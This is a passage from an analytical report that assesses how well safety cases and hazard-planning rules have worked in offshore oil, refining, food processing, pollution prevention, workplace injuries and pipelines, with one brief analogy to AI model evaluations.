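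Britain has more data, although the most impressive number is a prediction. HSE's 1995 evaluation looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. The estimates came from the companies, which had an interest in showing HSE that their improvements would work. HSE called this a "potential" reduction, but a year later Baily, who worked for HSE, presented it as something the industry had achieved.

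A better measure is the number of hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas). Piper Alpha began with one, and they are common enough to count. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied releases on British installations from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. The number fell by about 3.2% a year. They conclude that the decline reflects both the companies' and the regulator's commitment to the principles of the safety case.

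The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Oil became much more expensive over the period, so the effect of the price is hard to separate from the effect of time. They also had no data from before the regulations and no comparison with another country.

In their year-by-year estimates, the release rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level from 1996 to 2004 and was roughly 40% below that level from 2008 to 2010. (The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, so it probably reflects a problem with the data.) If the safety case was responsible, it is strange that the improvement took a decade to appear. Companies may have made their biggest changes before 1995, while writing their first cases, and the study would miss those. The later fall could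 have other causes, such as a joint campaign by HSE and the industry to reduce leaks.

Better reporting can also hide an improvement. Total releases include many minor ones, and HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* suggests that minor releases had surged earlier because companies had started reporting more of them. According to the same report, the more serious releases that the campaign targeted fell 19% over two years, from 139 to 113.

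The progress was not steady. Major and significant releases rose from 61 in 2008/09 to 85 in 2009/10, according to Mondaq's *HSE warns oil and gas industry to improve offshore safety*, and the rate of deaths and major injuries went from 106 to 192 per 100,000 workers. The next decade was better. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) gives these figures:

| | 2012 | 2021 |
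| --- | --- | --- |
| Major releases | 8 | 1 |
| Significant releases | 39 | 15 |
| Minor releases | 58 | 53 |
| Releases per million barrels of daily production | 67 | 67 |
| Reported injuries per 100,000 workers | 469 | 317 |

The release counts exclude spills of liquids such as diesel and helicopter fuel, which companies reported differently over the years. Serious releases fell sharply, but total releases fell only in line with production. Whether to judge safety by the number of releases or by the number relative to production isn't obvious, because an old platform that produces half as much oil as it once did still has nearly all of its pipes and valves, and any of them can leak.

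In 2024, inspectors still rated 30% of the topics they examined as poor or worse, although nobody died offshore that year (Moore 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). HSE inspects weaker operators more often, so the average installation is probably better than this figure suggests. But an accepted safety case doesn't guarantee good maintenance.

Comparing the years before and after Piper Alpha would make the regime look much more successful than the release data do. Accidents killed 380 men in the British offshore industry between 1965 and 2000, and 167 people died on Piper Alpha alone. Governments tend to pass safety laws after unusually bad years, so the following years usually look better whether or not the law works.

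After the fire, the government also separately required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, and companies redesigned platforms on their own initiative. When the Aberdeen researchers asked 21 companies about their safety management systems, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced them. Most of the others credited Cullen's report, but that report had recommended safety cases, so even the managers may not have been able to separate its influence from that of the regulations.

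### Texas City

The refinery tower in the HAZOP example closely resembles one at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting that tower kept pumping liquid in while almost none was leaving. The level gauge gave misleading readings and a high-level alarm failed. Liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and erupted into the open air, where the vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured about 180.

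The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that teams had done HAZOP studies of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, so the refinery had kept to OSHA's five-year schedule. But the studies did not deal properly with the danger of overfilling the tower, and no automatic system stopped the flow when the level got too high.

OSHA was unlikely to notice, because in the ten years before the explosion it had carried out only nine of its most thorough planned process safety inspections nationwide, none of them at a refinery. It had objected to a similar vent system at Texas City in 1992, when another company owned the refinery, but dropped the matter after the owner argued that the design complied with an industry guideline. This is a weakness of leaving the choice of measures to firms, since OSHA's standard requires equipment to follow "good engineering practices" and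 industry bodies write many of the documents that define them.

After the explosion, OSHA fined BP about $21 million for more than 300 violations. Four years later it proposed another $87 million in fines, mostly because it thought BP had not made the repairs it had agreed to. OSHA could impose large fines for violations, but it had done little to find them before the explosion.

Texas City is strong evidence that a company can produce the required analysis on time and still miss an obvious hazard. But one explosion can't show how many others the standard prevented. It's also unclear whether advance approval would have prevented this one, because a reviewer with thousands of analyses to read might have missed the same hazard.

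### Deepwater Horizon

Advance approval didn't help with the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for almost three months. The Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator, had already approved BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf.

The plan discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. One scientist it listed as a wildlife expert had died several years earlier. The campaign magazine Hazards reports that some emergency phone numbers were wrong or disconnected. Other large oil companies had very similar plans, which also covered walruses, because they had used the same consultants.

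More importantly, the plan overstated the size of spill that BP could handle. BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked roughly 60,000 barrels a day at first, and skimming boats collected only about 3% of the total. A regulator could have found this problem by asking for a realistic exercise, but only if it had first doubted BP's figure. The Minerals Management Service had little incentive to question it, because the agency both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it.

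The response plan was about cleaning up a spill, though, so its failure is weak evidence about whether planning can prevent a blowout. Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the US regime for offshore drilling was prescriptive. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster thought this was one of the problems and recommended something similar to the North Sea safety case. In remarks quoted by Hazards, the law professor Rena Steinzor objected that safety cases are secret and said the law should instead require companies to install the best available fail-safe technology.

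### Nimrod

The British armed forces also used safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger came from design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades.

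BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered this the best chance to discover the flaws and prevent the accident. But BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence accepted the work anyway. An outside firm that was supposed to give independent advice did not examine it properly either.

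Haddon-Cave thought much of the trouble came from assuming that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. This can happen with any safety case, because its purpose is to argue that something is safe, and an author who wants to reach that conclusion can easily overlook evidence against it.

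The Nimrod case is less informative about the offshore regime because the Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and decided whether to accept it, whereas HSE is independent of the offshore companies. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. The review recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and renaming the "safety case" a "risk case" to encourage authors to look for dangers.

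## What did hazard plans do in food production?

Food producers can find out about their mistakes much sooner than oil platform operators, because major accidents on platforms are so rare that a weak safety case can go unnoticed for years. A laboratory can test a chicken carcass for *Salmonella* within days, and US inspectors have collected thousands of samples since the government began requiring meat plants to write hazard plans.

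The plans follow HACCP, a method that dates from the 1960s. According to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012), the US space agency asked the Pillsbury Company to help it get safe food for its astronauts. Pillsbury's scientists studied food processing and transport to find the points where microbes were most likely to get in.

### A plan for cooked chicken

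The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) is the part of the US Department of Agriculture that regulates meat and poultry. FSIS's *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021) is based on seven principles. A plant that makes cooked chicken strips might apply them like this:

| Principle | What the plant might write |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Analyse the hazards | Raw chicken can carry *Salmonella*, which may survive if the oven is too cool |
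| 2. Find the critical control points | The oven, because no later step would kill the bacteria |
| 3. Set critical limits | The thickest strips reach at least 165°F (74°C) |
| 4. Monitor | A worker measures several strips every 30 minutes |
| 5. Correct failures | Hold everything cooked since the last good reading, then recook or destroy it; repair the oven |
| 6. Verify | A supervisor tests the thermometer every day and reviews the logs every week |
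| 7. Keep records | Times, temperatures, the worker's initials and any corrective action |

The plant has its own reason to monitor the oven often. Suppose the strips measure 170°F at 10:00 and 158°F at 10:30. Nobody knows when the oven began to fail, so the plant has to hold everything it has cooked since 10:00. If it took only one reading a day, it might have to hold a whole day's production, or recall some of it from shops.

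The hazard analysis is harder to get right. If the team overlooks raw chicken dripping onto the belt that carries the cooked strips, customers can get sick even when every temperature reading is above 165°F. The hazard studies at the Texas City refinery had a similar gap.

Slaughter plants also have a harder job than this one because they sell raw chicken and can't rely on an oven to kill pathogens that survive the earlier steps.

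### How US law adopted the method

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat and poultry, published its seafood rule in 1995, and it took effect in December 1997. FDA already inspected seafood plants for hygiene, and it added the HACCP checks to those inspections.

An outbreak of *E. coli* in 1993 pushed the meat industry toward hazard plans as well. Four children died and 623 people fell ill, and investigators traced the outbreak to undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015). The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) issued its rule requiring hazard plans in July 1996 and phased it in by January 2000, starting with the largest plants.

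FSIS's *HACCP Implementation* lists three parts of the meat rule besides hazard plans: limits on *Salmonella* for slaughter plants and producers of raw ground meat, written sanitation procedures for all plants, and *E. coli* testing by slaughter plants. Because the rule introduced all four requirements together, it is difficult to tell which of them caused any later improvement.

Juice was the next food to come under HACCP. Buzby and Crutchfield report that after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1996, a juice company pleaded guilty to violating food safety laws and agreed to pay a record $1.5 million fine. FDA proposed HACCP for juice in 1998 and adopted it in 2001.

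Congress extended a similar duty to many other food facilities in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, and FDA issued its main rule for human food in 2015. The foods covered by the rule cause about 903,000 illnesses a year, which cost $2.2 billion, but FDA did not quantify the rule's total health benefits (The Regulatory Review's *Stopping Contaminated Food Hazards Before They Arise* (2015)).

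### Who can reject a plan, and what do inspectors check?

Sources disagree about whether FDA has to approve a seafood processor's hazard plan. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) describes approval as a requirement, while Coglianese and Lazer wrote that the United States did not approve fish processors' plans in advance. Alberini and colleagues' data fit Coglianese and Lazer's account better, since in the first year 35% of the inspected plants that needed a plan were operating without one. Inspectors seem to have judged plans during their visits.

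The inspector's form was a grid that listed hazards, such as bacteria, parasites and chemicals, along one side and possible failures along the other. For example, the plan might omit a hazard or a critical limit, or the plant might not take the readings it had promised. Inspectors also watched production to see whether the records matched it. But Congress's auditors complained in 2001 that too many visits covered only paperwork, because the plant wasn't making the relevant product that day. FDA (2026) has inspectors complete a separate HACCP report for each product they evaluate.

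In meat and poultry plants, FSIS inspectors check whether staff carry out the tasks in the plan and write a report if they don't. They also collect samples for *Salmonella* tests. For broilers (young chickens), the original limit was 12 positive carcasses in a set of 51.

This was a fairly easy test. FSIS set the limit so that a plant with the average contamination from before the rule would pass 80% of the time. FSIS took its most serious action only after three failures in a row, and such a plant would have less than a 1% chance of that if the results were independent. A federal court ruled in 2001 that FSIS couldn't shut a plant just for failing these tests, even three times in a row.

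### What happened to contamination?

The table shows the percentage of samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*. The results for the first year of testing are from FSIS, and the later figures are from *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009).

| Product | Before the rule | 1998 (large plants) | 2000 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
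| Broilers | 20.0 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Pigs | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 36.4 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

Contamination in broilers nearly halved at first, based on 5,697 samples from 124 plants. By 2005 it had risen most of the way back to its original level, even though the plants still had to have HACCP plans. Under the same rule, contamination in ground beef kept falling.

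FSIS warned against crediting HACCP with all of the early improvement. The samples before and after the rule came from different mixes of plants, and test results also vary by season. Between 1998 and 2004, the share of broilers that tested positive averaged 9.8% in April and 16.6% in September, according to *Public Health Lessons from HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project* (Lange, 2007). A study that compared one autumn with the following spring could therefore find a large improvement even if the plant had changed nothing.

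There is little research on individual slaughterhouses. Wilhelm, Rajic and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of hazard analysis critical control point programs on microbial contamination*, looked for published studies with tests from before and after HACCP and found only 19. *Salmonella* fell significantly in all three poultry studies and two of the three pork studies, but in none of the eight beef studies. Beef carcasses may have had too little *Salmonella* for a reduction to show up. In the US data, at most 2.7% tested positive before the rule.

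### Did fewer people become ill?

The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service estimated that HACCP had reduced US foodborne illness by 20% by 2003, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. Williams and Ebel, two FSIS researchers, combined surveys of chicken slaughter plants with public health data and estimated that chicken caused 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses in 2000 than in 1995 (NCC Washington Report, 2012). Carcass contamination fell by 56% over those years. A further fall of 13% by 2007 did not lead to a statistically significant drop in illness.

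The figure of 190,000 people is an estimate. Most people with food poisoning never take a laboratory test, so researchers have to infer the total from confirmed cases and assumptions about where people caught the infection. The estimate also compares two periods, without a group of plants that was exempt from the rule, so it is reasonable evidence that cleaner chickens made fewer people ill but weaker evidence that hazard plans made the chickens cleaner.

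Hospital records are less encouraging. *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly* (Chui, Webb and colleagues, 2009) examined 27,790 Salmonella-related hospital stays among Americans aged 65 and over from 1991 to 2004, and tested whether the trend changed in 1997, when the meat rule began to apply. It found no change nationally. Its model implies that the hospitalisation rate fell by a little under 5% a year both before and after 1997.

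The trend did change in two of the nine regions. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast, but an earlier decline stopped in a southern region that included Alabama and Tennessee. A national rule that worked everywhere would probably have produced a more consistent pattern.

The hospital study doesn't rule out a benefit, though, because it includes *Salmonella* from every source, such as eggs and pets. If there are about 1.4 million infections a year, 190,000 fewer would be a drop of roughly a seventh, which other changes could hide.

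The juice rule has better evidence because researchers could compare juice with foods that the rule didn't cover. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used a "difference-in-differences" method on data from 1998 to 2008. They took the change in illnesses from juice and subtracted the change in illnesses from the other foods, which should remove the effect of anything that reduced illness from all foods. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

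That number is small compared with the estimate for chicken, but Americans consume much less risky juice than chicken. The data come from recorded illnesses and outbreaks, so a few large outbreaks can dominate them. Still, among these studies, this one provides the strongest evidence that a HACCP rule itself reduced illness.

### Did seafood plants follow their plans?

Alberini and colleagues studied compliance instead of illness, using records of 14,255 inspections at 4,443 seafood plants from the start of the programme to June 2002. Inspectors found at least one HACCP violation in 46% of inspections. In the most common violations, which involved bacteria, plants had missing or inadequate monitoring records or had failed to set a proper limit.

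The share of inspections with a violation fell from 54% in 1998 to 41% in 2001. But when Alberini and colleagues allowed for differences between plants and inspections, they found little evidence of a trend. A plant that broke the HACCP rules at one inspection was about 12 percentage points more likely to break them at the next.

They also estimated how likely each plant was to be inspected. Plants that were more likely to be inspected were less likely to break the older sanitation rules, but the threat of inspection had no statistically significant effect on HACCP violations. Alberini and colleagues (2008) report the same result in the published version, and add that following the HACCP rules did not improve plants' sanitation, although FDA had hoped it would.

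Inspections may have been too rare to have an effect. FDA aimed to inspect every plant once a year, but it inspected only 7% of the plants in the study that often, according to the University of Maryland's *Seafood Safety Regulations*. FDA gave some extra attention to riskier products, but it did not return sooner to plants with a record of violations. Small companies and inspectors were also still learning the system, so results might be better in later years.

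These results don't show that the seafood was dangerous, because a plant can break a record-keeping rule and still sell safe fish. But when a plant's records are poor, an inspector can't tell whether its fish was safe.

### Why the plans are hard to credit

Many meat plants had customers who demanded more than the government did. In 2000, about two-thirds of chicken plants had contracts with safety standards stricter than FSIS's. A restaurant chain that fears another hamburger outbreak can offer a supplier higher prices or guaranteed sales in return for cleaner meat.

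Ollinger and Moore used a survey of plants and *Salmonella* results from 2000 to try to separate the effect of this pressure from that of regulation. They attributed about a third of the reduction in contamination to required sanitation and HACCP tasks, and the rest to things managers chose to do, such as buying equipment. Contracts with customers or suppliers accounted for nearly half of the voluntary share. Their earlier article, *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry* (2008), put regulation's share at only 20%, so the split depends a lot on the method.

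The split may also understate the effect of planning. If a hazard analysis leads a manager to buy a better carcass-washing machine, the study counts the purchase as the manager's choice, even though a planning duty is supposed to prompt such choices. But the manager may instead have bought the machine to meet the *Salmonella* limit, which the study also places outside the required tasks.

The record of chicken plants after 2005 suggests that pressure over results matters. In 2006, FSIS threatened to publish chicken plants' results if the plants didn't improve, and in 2008 it began naming those with poorer scores. Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, followed 185 plants from 2000 to 2010. The average plant's share of positive samples stayed near 12% until 2006, then fell to between 5% and 7%. The plants already had HACCP plans, so the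 plans alone can't explain the change.

Even this doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because FSIS also began testing weaker plants more often and sharing genetic fingerprints of the bacteria with health agencies. Genetic fingerprinting can help investigators trace an illness to a particular plant, which gives the plant more reason to be careful. Better detection can also make recorded illness rise while food is getting safer. There was also no comparison group, because nearly all chicken plants were under federal inspection.

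Finally, contamination is an imperfect measure of illness. The usual test shows whether *Salmonella* is present on a carcass, but some types do not make people ill. When FSIS proposed stricter limits for chicken in 2010, critics pointed out that its test results did not track the number of human *Salmonella* cases.

### What did the plans cost?

From 1996 to 2000, meat and poultry plants spent about $380 million a year to comply with the 1996 rule and invested another $570 million, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*. *Managing for Safer Food* (Ollinger and Mueller, 2003) found that the required sanitation and process controls raised wholesale prices by only about 1%.

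The average understates the burden on small plants, because much of the work of writing a plan doesn't depend on how much food the plant sells. A $5,000 plan would take 20% of annual sales at a business that sells $25,000 of food a year, but 0.02% at one that sells $25 million. Almost a tenth of FDA's seafood inspections were at plants with sales below $25,000. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, says many small food businesses struggle with safety programmes because of start-up costs.

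Among seafood plants, HACCP violations were most common at those with sales of $5 million to $10 million, not at small plants. Perhaps those plants had more complicated production than small plants but lacked the specialist staff of the largest companies.

### Why food was a favourable case

Food regulators had several advantages. Scientists already knew the main hazards and how to kill or remove many of them. A worker can measure the temperature of a chicken strip in seconds and compare it with a limit based on years of laboratory research. Plants also make similar products every day, so a bad result can lead to a correction the same week, and regulators can compare hundreds of plants. Despite these advantages, contamination in chicken rose again while the plans were in force.

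An AI developer can run evaluations often, but nobody has established a score below which a model is safe. Food producers have such a threshold for chicken, because food scientists have established a safe temperature.

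## Do planning laws reduce pollution and injuries?

During the 1990s, fourteen US states required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution, while factories elsewhere did not have to. Researchers could therefore compare the regulated factories with a large group of similar ones not covered by these laws, which most studies of meat plants and oil platforms lacked.

Reported pollution was already falling, so a factory that polluted less after its state passed a planning law might have done so anyway. A 1986 federal law requires large factories to report their yearly releases of certain chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. By the mid-2000s, reported releases of over 300 chemicals had fallen by more than 45%, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*.

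### A worked example

Difference-in-differences, the method behind the juice study, deals with this problem by subtracting twice. Suppose the average factory's releases, in thousands of pounds a year, look like this:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States with a planning law | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Other states | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Difference | 0 | −20 | −20 |

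Factories in states with planning laws cut their releases by 40, while factories in states without them cut theirs by 20. If the first group would also have cut 20 without the laws, the laws account for the other 20.

This estimate assumes that, without the law, releases would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. But states that pass such laws may have voters who care more about pollution and who put pressure on factories in other ways. If factories in the planning states would have cut their releases by 30 anyway, the law caused a cut of only 10. Researchers can check whether releases followed similar trends in both groups before the law, and they can adjust for known differences, but they can't observe what the planning states would have done without the law.

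### What happened in the fourteen states

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared states with and without planning laws, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The laws required plants to write pollution-prevention plans and file public reports on their progress. Four states also made plants disclose how much of each toxic chemical they used, as well as how much they released.

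Bennear looked at the total weight of a plant's releases, the number of chemicals it reported, and whether it had taken steps to create less waste. The analysis adjusted for differences in residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and the plants and their parent companies, as well as for changes over time unrelated to the laws.

According to Stavins and Miller, who led the project that funded the work, plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants did, and were much more likely to take steps to prevent pollution. The size of the effect is less clear than its direction, because "30% more" can be read in two ways. If the other plants cut their releases by 20%, it could mean a cut of 26% or one of 50%.

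The result fits the theory that planning requirements work by leading plants to find cheap improvements. Stavins and Miller add that this keeps the total cost down, because the plants that can reduce pollution most cheaply make most of the reductions.

But the study can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the public progress reports. The reports make it easier to compare plants in the same industry, which might embarrass managers of the worst plants or show them what similar plants have achieved. A law that kept both the plans and the results private might achieve less.

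Disclosure alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because factories in every state had to report to the federal database. Stavins and Miller also studied chlorine manufacturers and found that those required to report were no more likely to switch to a cleaner technology or to close an old plant. But this was only one industry, and most of its progress came from new plants opening and old ones closing.

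### Massachusetts and the missing chemicals

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a group of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, the environmental group MassPIRG looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Companies negotiated to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed a planning law instead. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan.

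Most of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out some of the projects in their plans, but this doesn't show how much pollution the projects prevented. Reported releases are a more direct measure. They fell, but some of the decline may not be real.

Reported releases can fall by more than actual releases because a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent and releases 500 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases would probably fall to about 485 pounds, but it would no longer have to report them. The database would then show a fall of 500 pounds instead of about 15.

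Stavins and Miller describe a hypothetical plant that released 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reported 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second had dropped below the threshold. The plant's total depends on what the researcher assumes about the missing chemical:

| Assumption about the second chemical | Total releases in 1993 | Fall from 1,000 pounds |
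| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant stopped releasing it | 495 | 50.5% |
| Releases stayed the same | 995 | 0.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all plants | 970 | 3% |

At the time, government agencies and academic researchers usually made the first assumption when they added up releases.

Massachusetts was a good place to test how much this matters because its plants report how much of a chemical they use, on a form with an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting one. About a third of the plants that stopped answered it. The researchers used those answers, and how close each plant had been to the threshold, to predict the reasons for the rest. They concluded that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could come from chemicals dropping below the threshold. When they ranked plants from cleanest to dirtiest and split them into four groups, ignoring the problem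 could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

This doesn't mean that 40% of the effect in the fourteen-state study was false, because plants in every state could drop below the federal thresholds. If they did so equally often, the second subtraction would remove much of the error. The error is larger if planning pushes more plants just below the thresholds. In the worked example, suppose unreported chemicals still account for 8 at the average factory in the planning states and 2 elsewhere. The true figures after the law are then 68 and 82 instead of 60 and 80, and the law's effect is 14 instead of 20.

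### Other ways the numbers can mislead

Factories produce their own release figures, and a manager who has to publish a progress report has a reason to prefer the estimation method that gives the lowest number. But planning can also raise the figures if a factory finds leaks that nobody had counted, much as better reporting raised the recorded number of minor offshore releases.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another analysis of state pollution-prevention programmes, similarly argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify what plants tell them. So a fall in reported pollution is more convincing if someone has measured some of the pollution independently.

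Governments also tend to adopt several reforms at once. If a state passes a planning law and hires more pollution inspectors in the same year, a simple difference-in-differences study will count the inspectors' effect as part of the planning law's effect. Bennear's adjustment for other regulations reduces this problem, but only for reforms that the researcher knows about and can measure.

### Injuries in California

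Workplace injuries are easier to count than toxic releases, and since 1991 California has required every employer to plan how to prevent them. A model *Injury and Illness Prevention Program* on the San Francisco city government's website lists eight things the written programme must cover, including who is responsible for safety and how the employer will look for and correct hazards, train workers and investigate accidents.

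The rule covers every employer in the state, so there is no obvious group of exempt firms to use for comparison. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, instead looked at what happened after inspections. At businesses cited for breaking specific provisions, such as those on training workers, fixing hazards or investigating injuries, injury rates fell by at least 20% over the next two years, according to Safety+Health's *California’s IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. The researchers found no sign that the programme reduced injuries at other businesses.

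*Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (EHS Today, 2012) reports that California's injury and illness prevention programme can prevent injuries only if inspectors do more than review the written document. An inspector can spot a missing document in an office, but has to talk to workers or watch them to find out whether anyone trained them. The risk is paper compliance, which means having the required documents without doing what they describe.

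In Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), Mendeloff called the safety effects "real, but not very large". The 20% fall is consistent with this because it applies only to the businesses that inspectors cited for specific failures. If those businesses had 2% of the state's injuries, for example, a 20% fall among them would reduce the total by 0.4%.

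Bad luck can distort studies of inspections, as it can comparisons before and after Piper Alpha. If a warehouse that usually has ten injuries a year has fifteen and then gets an inspection, a return to ten will make the inspection seem to have cut injuries by a third, even if it changed nothing. Comparing businesses that received different kinds of citation helps, because inspectors visited all of them. This only partly solves the problem, since the businesses with the most serious failures may also have had the most room to improve. Randomly choosing which businesses to inspect would be a stronger test.

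The fines probably weren't the main reason for the improvement. The average fine for violating the rule was $125, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012), which is less than almost any serious safety measure costs. An inspector had also told the employer exactly what was wrong and might come back, which may have mattered more.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a newer study, also found that enrolling in the voluntary programme had only a weak and inconsistent association with injury rates, but that firms that went on to complete action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that kept people off work. The study covers the COVID-19 pandemic, but this figure leaves out COVID-19 cases. The firms that completed their plans may have been the ones that cared most about safety to begin with.

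Employers may also have learned to handle injury claims differently. If a worker sprains a wrist and the employer finds them a desk job for a week, the worker loses no working time, so the injury is left out of the count. The researchers note that something like this may have happened in a similar programme in Alberta, Canada.

### Pipelines

After several serious pipeline failures in the 1990s, the US government added a planning duty to its detailed rules on pipes, valves and welding. The Research and Special Programs Administration issued the first version in December 2000, requiring operators of pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids to "develop and follow" an integrity management program. Operators of large gas pipelines have had a similar duty since 2004. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) now administers both requirements.

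A gas company first works out which stretches of its pipeline could do the most harm if they failed, such as those that pass a school. For each stretch, it lists the threats, such as corrosion, bad welds and careless digging, and estimates the risk from each. It then chooses how to inspect the pipe. It might send a device called a "smart pig" through it to look for damage, or fill it with water at high pressure to see whether it holds. The company repairs the defects it finds and must inspect the pipe again within seven years.

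The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed the first ten years of the gas programme in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). It concluded that the requirements had kept failures from corrosion and defective materials low, but found no evidence that incidents overall had become less common on the pipelines the programme covered.

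The worst accident in that period happened in San Bruno, California, in 2010, when a gas pipeline ruptured under a residential area. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, had included the pipeline in its programme, but its records of the pipeline were incomplete and inaccurate. When the company assessed the risk, it ignored weld cracks it already knew about, and it chose an inspection method that couldn't detect such defects. The company's reviews of the programme were superficial, and the state regulator didn't notice the problems either.

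The programme doesn't cover pipelines outside populated areas, but it can still lead companies to inspect them, because a smart pig can't easily skip the stretches between towns. In Florida, one company inspected an entire 56.8-mile section of pipeline because parts of it were near people. If companies also repair the uncovered stretches, those get safer too, and using them as a comparison group will make the programme look less useful than it is.

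The same section later ruptured near a high school. The company had wrongly left that section out of its programme. It had also chosen an inspection tool designed to find metal loss, but the pipe failed because of cracks.

Other reforms make the results harder to interpret. A review for the Secretary of Transportation found no clear evidence that the programme had produced the benefits the government expected. It attributed recent safety improvements more to other rules, especially those meant to stop people from hitting pipelines while digging. The Department of Transportation's *Pipeline Safety Program Reviews* also found that companies' risk models were generally inadequate and that PHMSA needed more information to judge the programme's performance.

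The four goals that PHMSA reviewed after ten years were better inspections, more systematic management, stronger government oversight and greater public confidence. An agency can meet all four without showing that there are fewer explosions. In 2021, Congress's auditors were still telling PHMSA to develop ways to measure whether its latest changes to the liquid pipeline rules were working, and the agency agreed to do so (Anchondo, 2021, *Feds falling short on pipeline safety*).

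### Do the effects last?

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) says that management-based regulation seems to have reduced risks in some settings, but that its effect on behaviour may be hard to sustain. Bennear's study is among the sources it cites for the second point. Once managers have dealt with the easier problems, planning can become a paperwork exercise, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

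A fading effect can mean several things. Suppose a factory's first plan cuts its releases from 100 to 70, and its next three plans achieve nothing. The later plans may be a waste of time, but the factory still pollutes less than before. It would be worse if its releases rose back to their original level, as *Salmonella* in chicken nearly did. The measured effect could also shrink because factories in other states copied the same improvements. The law might then have done more good than the comparison suggests. A single average, such as Bennear's 30%, doesn't show which of these happened.

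The studies also suggest that enforcement matters more in some cases than in others. Many Massachusetts firms carried out projects the law didn't require, probably because using less of an expensive chemical saves money. In California, injuries fell only where inspectors checked more than the written plan. This roughly fits the earlier model of a firm's incentives.

Small firms may need help as well as pressure. According to the National Academies, some small companies covered by the chemical accident rules stored hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions, so the rule increased the danger in those cases. Local gas companies had trouble writing pipeline plans, and PHMSA supported software that generates a plan from a company's answers to a set of questions. The software makes planning easier, although a company could presumably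 answer the questions without learning much about its pipes.

### From frequent harms to disasters

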